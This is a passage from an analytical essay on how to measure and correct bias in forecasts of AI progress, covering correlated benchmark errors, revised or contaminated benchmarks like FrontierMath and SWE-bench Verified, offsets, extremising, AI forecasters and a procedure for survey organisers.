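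Nobody has directly measured the correlation between forecast errors, but several studies have measured how closely benchmark scores correlate. A common method finds the weighted total of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that this total accounts for 79.4% of the variation among leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gets 75% from a similar analysis of 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

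These figures probably overstate the correlation between forecasting errors. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks look closely related, as Epoch AI warns. Forecasters already expect newer models to be better, so their errors come only from departures from the improvement they expected. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) partly avoids the problem by comparing models released at around the same time. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.43 for models since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, though the second figure comes from just four models. Even if errors had a correlation of only 0.43, 20 questions would provide only as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

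The reason the scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that any improvement helps everywhere, or developers may be working on many separate skills at once because customers want them all. In the second case, forecasters could be surprised by progress in coding but not in mathematics. Epoch AI sees some evidence for the second explanation in Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be good at using computers and writing code but weaker at mathematics and at interpreting images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, with exceptions for models that specialise.

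A single announcement can affect several forecasting questions. OpenAI's o3, for example, raised the best reported scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so anyone who had made year-end forecasts for these benchmarks the day before would probably have wanted to raise both forecasts.

But the final errors in the AI Digest survey were almost uncorrelated. If we assume the forecasters were unbiased, we can estimate the correlation by dividing the average product of each pair of errors by the mean squared error. The errors were +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7, which give an average product of 6.4 and a mean squared error of 152.4, so the correlation is 6.4 ÷ 152.4 = 0.04. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because an unbiased group would get a similar figure in any year when the shared surprise happened to be small, even if it was large in other years.

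### How many separate years there are

Comparing forecasts from different years is the best way to address correlated errors. A new kind of model may surprise everyone once, but forecasters who have seen it should take it into account next time. If their forecasts are still too low, a single surprise can't explain both misses.

Four years have fixed-date benchmark forecasts from sizeable groups.

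| Results due | Forecasters | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hypermind | Too low on three of four benchmarks |
| June 2023 | Hypermind | Far too low on MMLU, within range on MATH |
| 2024 | XPT | Too low on MATH and MMLU |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest | Too low on three of four, by little on average |

All four years lean towards underestimation. If each year were equally likely to lean either way, all four would lean towards underestimation one time in 16, and all four would lean the same way, in either direction, one time in eight.

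The four years are suggestive evidence of a lasting bias, but they are not fully independent. The Hypermind forecasts for 2023 and the XPT forecasts for 2024 both date from 2022, before the release of GPT-4. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, GPT-4 set the June 2023 record on MMLU, and a specially trained version set the record on MATH. The same surprise therefore contributed to the errors in both years. The direction of the errors also depends on the choice of forecasters. Steinhardt's own small errors in 2023 went in both directions, and in 2025 the tiny Metaculus groups' forecasts were too high on average.

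The record is therefore worth perhaps three independent tests, and the most recent of them is close to neutral.

### Questions that settle early

Questions about when AI will reach a milestone have a different problem, which is that they resolve sooner when progress is fast and can stay open for years when it is slow. Suppose that in 2025 someone forecasts that five milestones will each arrive in 2030, and they arrive in 2026, 2028, 2030, 2032 and 2034. The forecasts are right on average, but an analyst who scores only the milestones that have arrived by the end of 2028 will see two, both earlier than forecast, and could wrongly conclude that the forecaster tends to underestimate progress.

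| Checked at the end of | Milestones reached | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | +4 years |
| 2028 | 2 | +3 years |
| 2030 | 3 | +2 years |
| 2032 | 4 | +1 year |
| 2034 | 5 | 0 |

The analyst would find underestimation of progress at every check until the last one, nine years after the forecasts.

A question with a fixed date avoids this problem because milestones that haven't arrived by that date count as much as those that have. If the forecaster had given each of the five milestones a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, her forecasts would have been right on average, since two did. The analyst would have known this in 2028.

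Of the four XPT questions, only the olympiad question asked for a date. It could be scored because AI won gold in July 2025. If AI had taken longer, the question would still be open. Without this question, the chance that unbiased forecasters would get the superforecasters' results rises from 5% to 8%, assuming a correlation of 0.6.

The Millennium Prize Problem that AI solved in September 2026 is a more extreme case, since the median date in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. If the solution had come after the median date, nobody could have known that until 2055. Suppose the researchers thought the problem had the same chance of being solved each year until it was solved. A 50% chance over 30 years then implies a 4% chance within the first 21 months. If a survey asked about 25 milestones with similar dates, we should expect about one of them to arrive that early even if the researchers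 were right about the odds.

An analyst has to judge a survey on all its milestones, including those that haven't happened. The analyst can add up the probabilities that respondents gave for each milestone arriving by a certain date, then compare the total with the number that arrived by then. If the probabilities add up to three but nine milestones arrived, the respondents did underestimate progress.

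Scoring benchmark forecasts such as LEAP's early causes the same problem. Steinhardt faced it in 2023, when he wanted to judge XPT forecasts for 2024. He therefore also compared them with newer forecasts from Metaculus, whose users had an extra year of information. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that Metaculus gave MMLU performance a 50% chance of exceeding a level that superforecasters had given it only a 5% chance of exceeding, and domain experts a 30% chance. This method can detect errors in both directions, but it is only as reliable as the newer forecasts.

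### When the benchmark changes

Sometimes the measured outcome changes after a forecast is made. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Human reviewers then checked the results, and on June 12 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set, Tiers 1 to 3, and removed five. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

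A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because the marker rejects correct answers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the new version are higher across the board, though the models rank similarly.

The AI Digest median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, which looked almost perfect against the outcome of 40.7%. But 128 of the 300 problems in the main set later needed correction or removal. In the extreme case where AI could get no credit for any of those, it had solved 71% of the sound problems, and a forecaster who had meant to predict its ability was about 31 points too low. The real gap was probably smaller, since AI may still have got credit for correct answers to some of the faulty problems, but the faults did hide some underestimation of what AI could do.

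The revision has the opposite effect for LEAP. In 2025 the median expert forecast 75% for 2030, and AI had scored 94% by September 2026, three months after the correction. The 94% is presumably a score on the new version, but the experts were forecasting scores on the old one. If nobody could get credit for the faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old main set was 57%, so no AI could ever have reached the forecast 75%. The last record before the revision is consistent with that limit. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the rest, or about half overall. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version in June. Some of that jump came from a better model and some from a better answer key, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much came from each.

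FrontierMath scores in 2025 also differed by tester. OpenAI's own testing gave o3 about 24%, while the highest o3 score in Epoch AI's testing, which decided the forecasting question, was 18.7%. Someone who started from 24% and predicted the year's gain perfectly would have overestimated the final score by about five points.

Faults in SWE-bench Verified push scores both up and down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that were missing from the instructions. For example, one required a function called `get_annotation`, so a solution that fixed the bug but used a different name would fail.

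Yet the models' training data also included some of the answers. The problems come from public software projects, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included an imperfect recollection of a release note about the feature the hidden test required.

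The AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. A rough calculation shows how much the faults could matter:

- If the best system failed all 82 faulty problems, it solved 97% of the sound ones, and the forecast was 9 points too low for those.
- If it owed 31 of its solutions to memory, its score without them would be 75%, and the forecast was 13 points too high.
- If it solved 31 of the faulty problems from memory and failed the other 51, it solved 89% of the sound ones, and the forecast was 1 point too low.

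All three cases assume that the record-holder resembled GPT-5.2 or failed every faulty problem, and memory may also have helped with sound problems. The forecast overestimated the published score, but it is unclear whether it overestimated programming ability.

The software around a model also affects its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade to its testing software in February 2026 significantly improved the scores of previously tested models. Epoch AI also notes that a major update to OSWorld in July 2025, halfway through the forecast year, changed most of the tasks. It is hard to say which way that shifted the 12.6-point error.

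Faulty benchmarks therefore don't account for the underestimation in general. Faults in FrontierMath made the LEAP error look larger than it was, but they hid an error in 2025. Organisers could prevent much of this confusion by keeping the original version of each test and running new models on both that version and the revised one.

### Who chooses the questions

People usually write forecasting questions about benchmarks that look hard but might soon become solvable, and rarely about ones that AI has already mastered or that seem hopeless. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the best models do poorly attract more attention.

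The choice of questions can make forecasts too low even when forecasters are right about AI progress overall. Suppose ten benchmarks start at 10%. Over the next year, five rise to 60% and five to 20%, and forecasters correctly expect an average of 40%. A question writer who has a good sense of what developers are working on chooses four of the fast-rising benchmarks and one of the slow ones. The average outcome on these five is 52%, so forecasters who answer 40% each time are 12 points too low on average.

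The forecasters could have asked why someone had picked those benchmarks, so this is still their error. But it would be wrong to add 12 points to their forecasts for benchmarks chosen another way.

Whether forecasts look biased can depend on the mix of questions, as a tournament on Metaculus shows. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had clear results by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the crowd's probability distribution and found no sign of bias overall. But the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its economic forecasts, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain the difference.

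The crowd seemed too cautious about AI on the benchmark questions, but seemed to expect too much progress on those about computing and papers. Prieto doubts that all the questions in the second group were about AI progress. Some were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is therefore more relevant. But an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions in 2021 had found weak signs that Metaculus users expected too much progress, so the direction of the misses may not be stable.

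### Who chooses the misses

People who look back at forecasts also choose which ones to write about. The most famous error in AI forecasting is probably the Hypermind forecast for MATH in 2022. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* quotes an XPT participant who cited it as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The quoted passage doesn't mention that forecasters in the same contest overestimated progress on robustness.

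Forecasts about a single company can miss in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The scenario also predicted a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, but according to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI didn't reach that level until October. A writer could cite the revenue to argue that even the boldest forecasters were too cautious, or the valuation to argue the opposite. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra remarks on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for 2025 were too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, the reverse of what people usually say about AI forecasts.

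Praise for successful forecasters has the same weakness. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and a training run of about the right size in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions, such as a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, did not. Nardo concludes that forecasters are much better at predicting capabilities than politics.

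People reread Kokotajlo's scenario because it turned out well. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all six right. Someone reviewing that person's record would see great skill. Kokotajlo's predictions were far more detailed than coin tosses, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them, but a fair estimate of how well people forecast AI would have to include the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

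The contests avoid this particular problem because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers and then published all the results. The case that experts are biased towards predicting too little progress should rest mainly on the contests rather than on individual retrospectives.

### Separating a bias from a run of shocks

A forecast error can be divided into a lasting bias, a shock shared by all the questions in a year, and a part specific to each question. Adding more questions about the same year averages out only the question-specific part, so averaging out the shocks requires forecasts for more years.

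The table estimates how many years it would take to distinguish a bias from zero if the bias were 6.55 points, the average error in the AI Digest survey. It assumes that a typical error is 12 points, that shocks in different years are independent, and that the average error has to be at least two standard errors from zero.

| Correlation within a year | Years with 4 questions each | Years with 20 questions each |
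|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 9 |

If the correlation is 0.6, asking five times as many questions saves only a year. Switching to half-year forecasts wouldn't save any time. A steady bias would have half as long to build up, so it would be half as large, while the typical shock would shrink by only about 30%. The analyst would therefore need twice as many forecast periods, each half as long.

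A test for lasting bias would be stronger if it included subjects that don't share the same shocks. A new reasoning model may raise scores in both mathematics and coding, but it has less effect on how many self-driving cars a city allows. If forecasts were too low in several unrelated areas in the same year, a single advance would be unlikely to explain the errors. So far, forecasts outside language and coding have often been too high.

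Years without a major advance are especially useful for telling a lasting bias from bad luck. Suppose that benchmark scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and that each year there is a 25% chance of an advance that adds another 20. The average rise is 15 points. Someone who always forecasts 15 has no bias, but on average she will be 5 points too high in three years out of four and 15 points too low in the fourth. If a forecaster is too low even in years without a major advance, a run of such advances can't explain those misses.

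Most surveys ask for medians, though, and median forecasts can look biased when the large surprises are mostly in one direction. The median rise in this example is 10 points, and someone who forecasts it every year will have an average error of −5 points, even though she is exactly right in the quiet years. If forecasters gave whole distributions, analysts could distinguish this effect from a real bias by checking whether outcomes exceeded the median about half the time. Analysts would also need to decide what counts as a major advance before seeing the errors, or they might label a year quiet just because the forecasts were good.

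Ideally, therefore, the same people would forecast every year, with fixed dates, unchanged tests and benchmarks drawn at random from a list made in advance. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, but many of its questions won't resolve for years. The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey will add one more year of results.

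## Which correction fits which kind of error

To improve next year's forecasts, survey organisers have to choose a correction now, without waiting a decade to find out whether forecasters have a lasting bias or have just had a run of surprises. A correction that removes one kind of error can add to another.

### Averaging more people

Suppose the members of a panel are all 10 points too low on average, and their individual forecasts scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 15 points. Leaving aside events nobody could foresee, the average of n independent forecasters has an expected mean squared error of

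MSE = 10² + 15² ÷ n = 100 + 225 ÷ n

| Forecasters averaged | MSE | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 18.0 points |
| 5 | 145 | 12.0 points |
| 10 | 122.5 | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 102.3 | 10.1 points |

A panel of ten people cuts the error from 325 to 122.5. Adding another 90 people reduces it by only about 20 more, and no number of people can bring it below 100. In a panel of three or more, the shared bias contributes more to the error than the noise does.

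A scatter of 15 points is realistic, since LEAP's experts disagreed by about that much over the share of work hours AI will assist in 2030. LEAP has 339 experts, so even if all their disagreement were noise, it would add less than 1 to the mean squared error of their average. The AI Digest survey had about as many answers to each benchmark question. Recruiting more people of the same kind would therefore do little to improve the accuracy of either survey.

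Large panels can also give a false sense of precision. In the example, the average of 100 forecasters has a standard error of only 1.5 points but is 10 points off.

Training also mainly reduces noise, as the Good Judgment Project's tutorial did. It is therefore most useful to someone who relies on one or two experts, because averaging the forecasts of a panel of several hundred removes most of that noise anyway.

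Clearer questions help panels of any size, because many people can share a misunderstanding. Epoch AI found that some AI Digest respondents with low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified had started from a best score of 55%, although the organisers later added o3's 71.7% to the survey. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its seven problems. The survey gave the maximum for each problem under "more info", but their explanations suggest they hadn't considered it. Showing the latest score and the maximum beside the answer box would prevent both mistakes.

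### Which average to use

In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) used the bias-information-noise model they had built earlier to compare ways of combining forecasts. They applied each method to the Good Judgment Project's geopolitical forecasts.

Taking the plain mean of people's probabilities reduced noise, but it also increased bias and lost information. For untrained individuals forecasting 30 days ahead, the noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by 0.07, and the other two effects worsened it by 0.02. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so random errors in a forecast near 100% mostly lower it. If three people say 60%, 90% and 99%, their mean is 83%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 92%.

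Satopää and colleagues removed almost all of the side effect by using probits, a scale that stretches the extremes in much the same way. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging also helped, but nobody has a principled way to decide in advance how many to drop.

| Method | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Worse | Worse | Much better |
| Mean of probits | Little change | Little change | Much better |
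| More weight on recent or accurate forecasters | Slightly better | Slightly better | Much better |
| Mean of probits, recalibrated on past results | Better | Better | Better, with a risk of overfitting |
| Prediction market | Better | Better | Better |

When the researchers combined recalibration with weighting, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias. But it sometimes added noise to the longer-range forecasts, probably because the rule was partly fitted to chance patterns in past results. These forecasts looked at most 60 days ahead, a much shorter period than most AI forecasts cover.

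Averages of untrained people's forecasts improved only a little as the crowd grew from five to 75. For superforecasters, no method that works without past results did significantly better than an ordinary average. This suggests that the superforecasters already had much the same information and that most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving every forecaster a relevant base rate and then averaging the probits of their forecasts. This could make forecasts on AI questions worse if the organiser picks the wrong base rate, such as the rate at which people had solved Millennium Prize Problems. For a benchmark question, a better starting point would be how fast scores usually rise on new AI benchmarks.

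### Asking AI systems instead

An AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). These systems have improved quickly. Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions in its 2026 tournament, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters in early 2026. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

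AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus' summer cup on August 20, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that make these agents, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

An organiser can run the same system many times and average the answers for much less than it costs to hire a panel. This reduces noise, but not a bias that every run shares. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it from getting too close to 0% or 100%.

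AI forecasters seem to share human forecasters' bias on questions about AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution to one. Some experts Alexander spoke to doubt that there is a general problem, and a single miss on a 5% forecast can be bad luck. But good results on elections and sport are weak evidence that a system will be unbiased about AI.

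The AI systems may also be less independent of people than they look. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions that prediction markets are already pricing. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a correlation of 0.994 as evidence that GPT-4.5 was copying prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable. If an AI copies a human crowd, averaging its forecasts with the crowd's adds no new information.

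### Adding an offset

The natural remedy for a steady bias is to add a constant to every new forecast. The constant is the average of outcome minus forecast over past questions, preferably calculated in log-odds so that the corrected forecast can't exceed 100%.

An offset with the right sign can still make forecasts worse if it is too large. If forecasts are b too low on average, adding c to each one changes the mean squared error by c² − 2bc, so the offset helps only if c is between zero and 2b. An offset of exactly 2b leaves the forecasts too high by b on average, with the same mean squared error as before.

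Nobody appears to have published a test of this remedy on AI forecasts, but existing figures allow a small one. Hypermind's first forecast for MATH was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. In log-odds, these are −1.93 and 0.01, so the offset is +1.94. Its MMLU forecast was 57.1% and the result was 68%, so the offset is +0.47. The table applies each offset to the AI Digest forecasts for the end of 2025.

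| Benchmark | Forecast | With MATH offset | With MMLU offset | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 98% | 92% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 92% | 72% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 91% | 71% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 82% | 52% | 40.7% |
| MSE in points | 152 | 617 | 86 | |

The MATH offset would have made every forecast too high and quadrupled the mean squared error. On FrontierMath, it would have replaced a nearly perfect forecast with one that was 42 percentage points too high. The MMLU offset would have nearly halved the error in percentage points, but would have reduced the error in log-odds only from 0.42 to 0.39. The 2025 forecasts were too low by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, so any upward offset smaller than 0.54 would have reduced the error on that scale.

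In 2022, an organiser would have had no reason to prefer the MMLU offset to the other one. Averaging the two offsets gives +1.20, which moves the FrontierMath forecast to 69% and almost doubles the mean squared error, to 288.

If the MATH question had closed a day earlier, before Minerva, the offset would have been −0.66 and lowered the FrontierMath forecast from 40% to 26%.

An offset can work over a shorter gap when the crowd and the benchmark stay the same. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Adding the previous year's offset of +0.47 in log-odds raises it to 81%, much closer to the result of 86.4%.

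Forecasters may have already learned from their mistakes, in which case applying an offset corrects for those mistakes twice. Steinhardt had seen the 2022 results when he made his forecasts for 2023, and his MATH forecast was slightly too high. A group of 22 people on Metaculus forecast a 2025 FrontierMath result of 42.4%, and applying the MATH offset would have raised that to 84%.

Offsets also transfer poorly between groups. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so raising that scenario's forecasts would have made them worse. The 2021 analysis of Metaculus questions that Prieto mentions would have led an organiser to lower forecasts, but the benchmark forecasts in Prieto's later analysis were already too low.

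The small offset from 2025 would not have helped much in 2026 either. Adding +0.27 to Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 raises it to 38%, but AI had reached 94% by September. Part of that gap comes from the June correction of the benchmark, which no offset could have accounted for.

The result is similar for the hardest FrontierMath problems. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money market on one of the 2026 AI Digest questions, had a median forecast of about 64% in an early snapshot. The offset raises this to 70%. In a later snapshot, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* showed a 98.9% chance that the score would be at least 80%.

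### Shrinking the offset

An organiser with only one or two past rounds should apply part of the measured offset. The right fraction depends on how much of the average error is likely to come from lasting bias:

weight = B ÷ (B + S ÷ k + Q ÷ (kn))

Here k is the number of past rounds and n is the number of questions in each. B is the variance of lasting bias, which reflects how far from zero the analyst thinks such biases usually are. S is the variance of the shocks shared by all questions in a round, and Q is the variance of the errors specific to each question. The offset is the weight times the average past error. The formula assumes that the bias, the shared shocks and the question-specific errors are normally distributed, that rounds are independent, and that a bias in either direction was equally likely before the results came in.

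Nobody knows these variances for AI forecasts. The table assumes, in log-odds, that B is 0.1, S is 0.2 and Q is 0.4.

| Past rounds | Weight with 1 question each | Weight with 4 each | Weight with 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 25% | 31% |
| 4 | 40% | 57% | 65% |
| 10 | 63% | 77% | 82% |

Running the four-question survey for three more years raises the weight by 32 percentage points, whereas asking 20 questions instead of four in a single round raises it by only six.

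With these assumptions, the MATH miss alone gets a weight of 14%, which reduces the offset from 1.94 to 0.28. The FrontierMath forecast then rises from 40% to 47% instead of 82%, and the mean squared error for the four 2025 benchmarks falls from 152 to about 90. By luck, 0.28 is almost exactly the best offset, but doubling B gives an offset of 0.49, which would still have helped slightly. The 2025 offset shrinks from 0.27 to 0.07, so the organisers of the 2026 survey would have been right to leave the forecasts almost unchanged.

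### Stretching and shrinking

When forecasts are too far apart or too close together, the remedy is to multiply each forecast's distance from the average by the sensitivity slope. This needs even more caution than an offset, because a slope estimated from a few questions can easily be wrong. For the 2025 benchmarks, the best rule for the AI Digest medians was to multiply them by 0.795 and add 19.4 points. Applying that rule to the small Metaculus groups' early forecasts for the same four benchmarks raises their mean squared error from 192 to 254, because those forecasts needed to be spread out and the rule pulls them closer together.

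For probabilities, an analyst can use a straight line in log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

The offset a corrects bias, and the slope b corrects forecasts that are too timid or too bold. Le fitted this formula to prediction markets and found that the corrections differed by subject. In a more flexible check, events priced at 75 cents had a true chance of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between the measured slopes was estimation noise. Slopes estimated from a few rounds should therefore be adjusted towards 1, just as offsets should be adjusted towards zero.

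A value of b above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, a correction forecasters call extremising. It offsets the underreaction that comes from averaging forecasts by people with different information. Suppose an AI milestone has a 50% chance before anyone looks at the evidence. Two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that favours it by three to one, so each says 75%. Together, the evidence favours the milestone by nine to one, which implies 90%, but the average forecast is still 75%. Doubling the log-odds of that average gives 90%.

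If two forecasters both said 75% after reading the same article, 75% would already be right, and extremising it to 90% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.188 to 0.21. The organiser therefore needs to know whether forecasters relied on different evidence, which is a good reason to ask them for explanations.

Extremising also makes a shared bias worse when the forecasts are on the wrong side of 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would have lowered the 5% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem to 1.2%, and the event happened within months. The regularised Bayesian method that Satopää and colleagues tested usually extremises away from a shared starting probability, which they set at 50%. It reduced bias in the geopolitical tournament, but it could have increased bias on this question.

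When people revise their forecasts repeatedly, an analyst can correct the size of the revisions instead of the forecasts themselves. If past revisions were a third too large, multiplying new ones by 0.75 removes the overreaction. The AI Digest median for FrontierMath jumped by about a third too much after the o3 announcement. But one case can't justify a general rule, and shrinking every revision would make forecasts adjust more slowly when progress really had accelerated.

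### Allowing for shocks

Adjusting a point forecast cannot remove the error caused by an unforeseeable advance. Forecasters can only give such events enough probability beforehand. For 2024, Steinhardt and the XPT's AI experts had almost the same median forecast on MATH, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the Metaculus crowd in August 2023 gave a 7% chance that the result would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. He credits the difference to having practised calibration more.

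An organiser can widen forecasters' ranges by a factor learned from past results. For example, the AI Digest respondents' revenue ranges were meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, but only 58% of them did. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges should be about 1.6 times as wide. However, all of those ranges were for a single outcome, so one surprising year could account for the shortfall.

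Widening the ranges does not correct a real bias. If forecasts are too low every year, wide enough ranges will contain the outcomes, but the outcomes will keep landing near the top.

A few explicit rates of progress can be more useful for making decisions than one wide range. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues used, suggests three rates to compare with the historical one: 1.3, 2 and 3 times as fast. Suppose AI can complete three-hour tasks now, and that the length doubles every eight months at the historical rate. After 16 months, AI could complete 12-hour tasks at the historical rate, and tasks of about 18, 48 and 192 hours at the three faster rates.

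| Rate of progress | Task length after 16 months |
|---|---|
| Historical | 12 hours |
| 1.3 times as fast | 18 hours |
| Twice as fast | 48 hours |
| Three times as fast | 192 hours |

A company that prepares only for the 48-hour forecast could be unprepared if the result is higher or lower. It could instead decide now what it will do at 18, 48 and 192 hours, and measure often enough to tell which case it is in.

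Organisers can ask forecasters for separate answers under each rate, as Karger and colleagues did. AI forecasters may not yet answer such conditional questions well. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about late 2025 that they did significantly worse on them, and it is preparing a new test.

### Beating a simple trend

An organiser should check that the corrected forecasts beat a simple trend line, which takes almost no effort to draw, before adopting any of these corrections. In the XPT, a rule that continued the current trend did at least as well as the group medians across all subjects.

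Steinhardt's two benchmarks show that the rule can both help and mislead. On MMLU, repeating the previous year's gain in log-odds gives 85% for June 2023, which is very close to the result and closer than Hypermind's forecast, even with the offset applied.

On MATH, the same rule gives a forecast of 93%, but the actual result was 69.6%. Almost all of the previous year's gain had come from one model, and nothing comparable followed. Steinhardt made a much better forecast by listing possible improvements.

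Extrapolating the revenue trend would also have given too low a forecast for 2025, though a closer one than the survey median. According to Epoch AI, many AI Digest respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct, up-to-date starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which would have reduced the median's error by a little over a fifth.

### A procedure for survey organisers

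1. Choose benchmarks at random from a list made in advance. For each one, fix the version, the deadline and the rules for an acceptable score. Show respondents the latest score, its date and the highest score possible.

2. Ask for a median and an 80% range before respondents see anyone else's answers. Ask which starting figure and rate of growth they used, and what evidence mattered most. LEAP's experts wrote an average of 92 words per explanation, so this is practical even with busy people.

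3. Record who answered, when, and which wording and starting score they saw. Ask some respondents the same questions again two weeks later to measure noise. Invite the same people back each year.

4. Before the results come in, choose the scale, the averaging method and the rule for the trend line. Run several AI forecasters many times each, and keep their answers separate from the human ones.

5. Publish the uncorrected median, the corrected forecast and the trend. Keep all three even if one looks foolish later.

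6. After the deadline, calculate the bias, slope and residual separately for each year and subject. Check how often the ranges contained the outcomes, and compare the AI systems' errors on AI questions with their errors on other subjects.

7. Test each correction on a year that played no part in estimating it. Satopää and colleagues left out one question at a time, but AI questions from the same year share too many surprises for that to be a fair test. Use a correction only if it beats both the uncorrected median and the trend in most of the years left out, and shrink it until there are many more of them.
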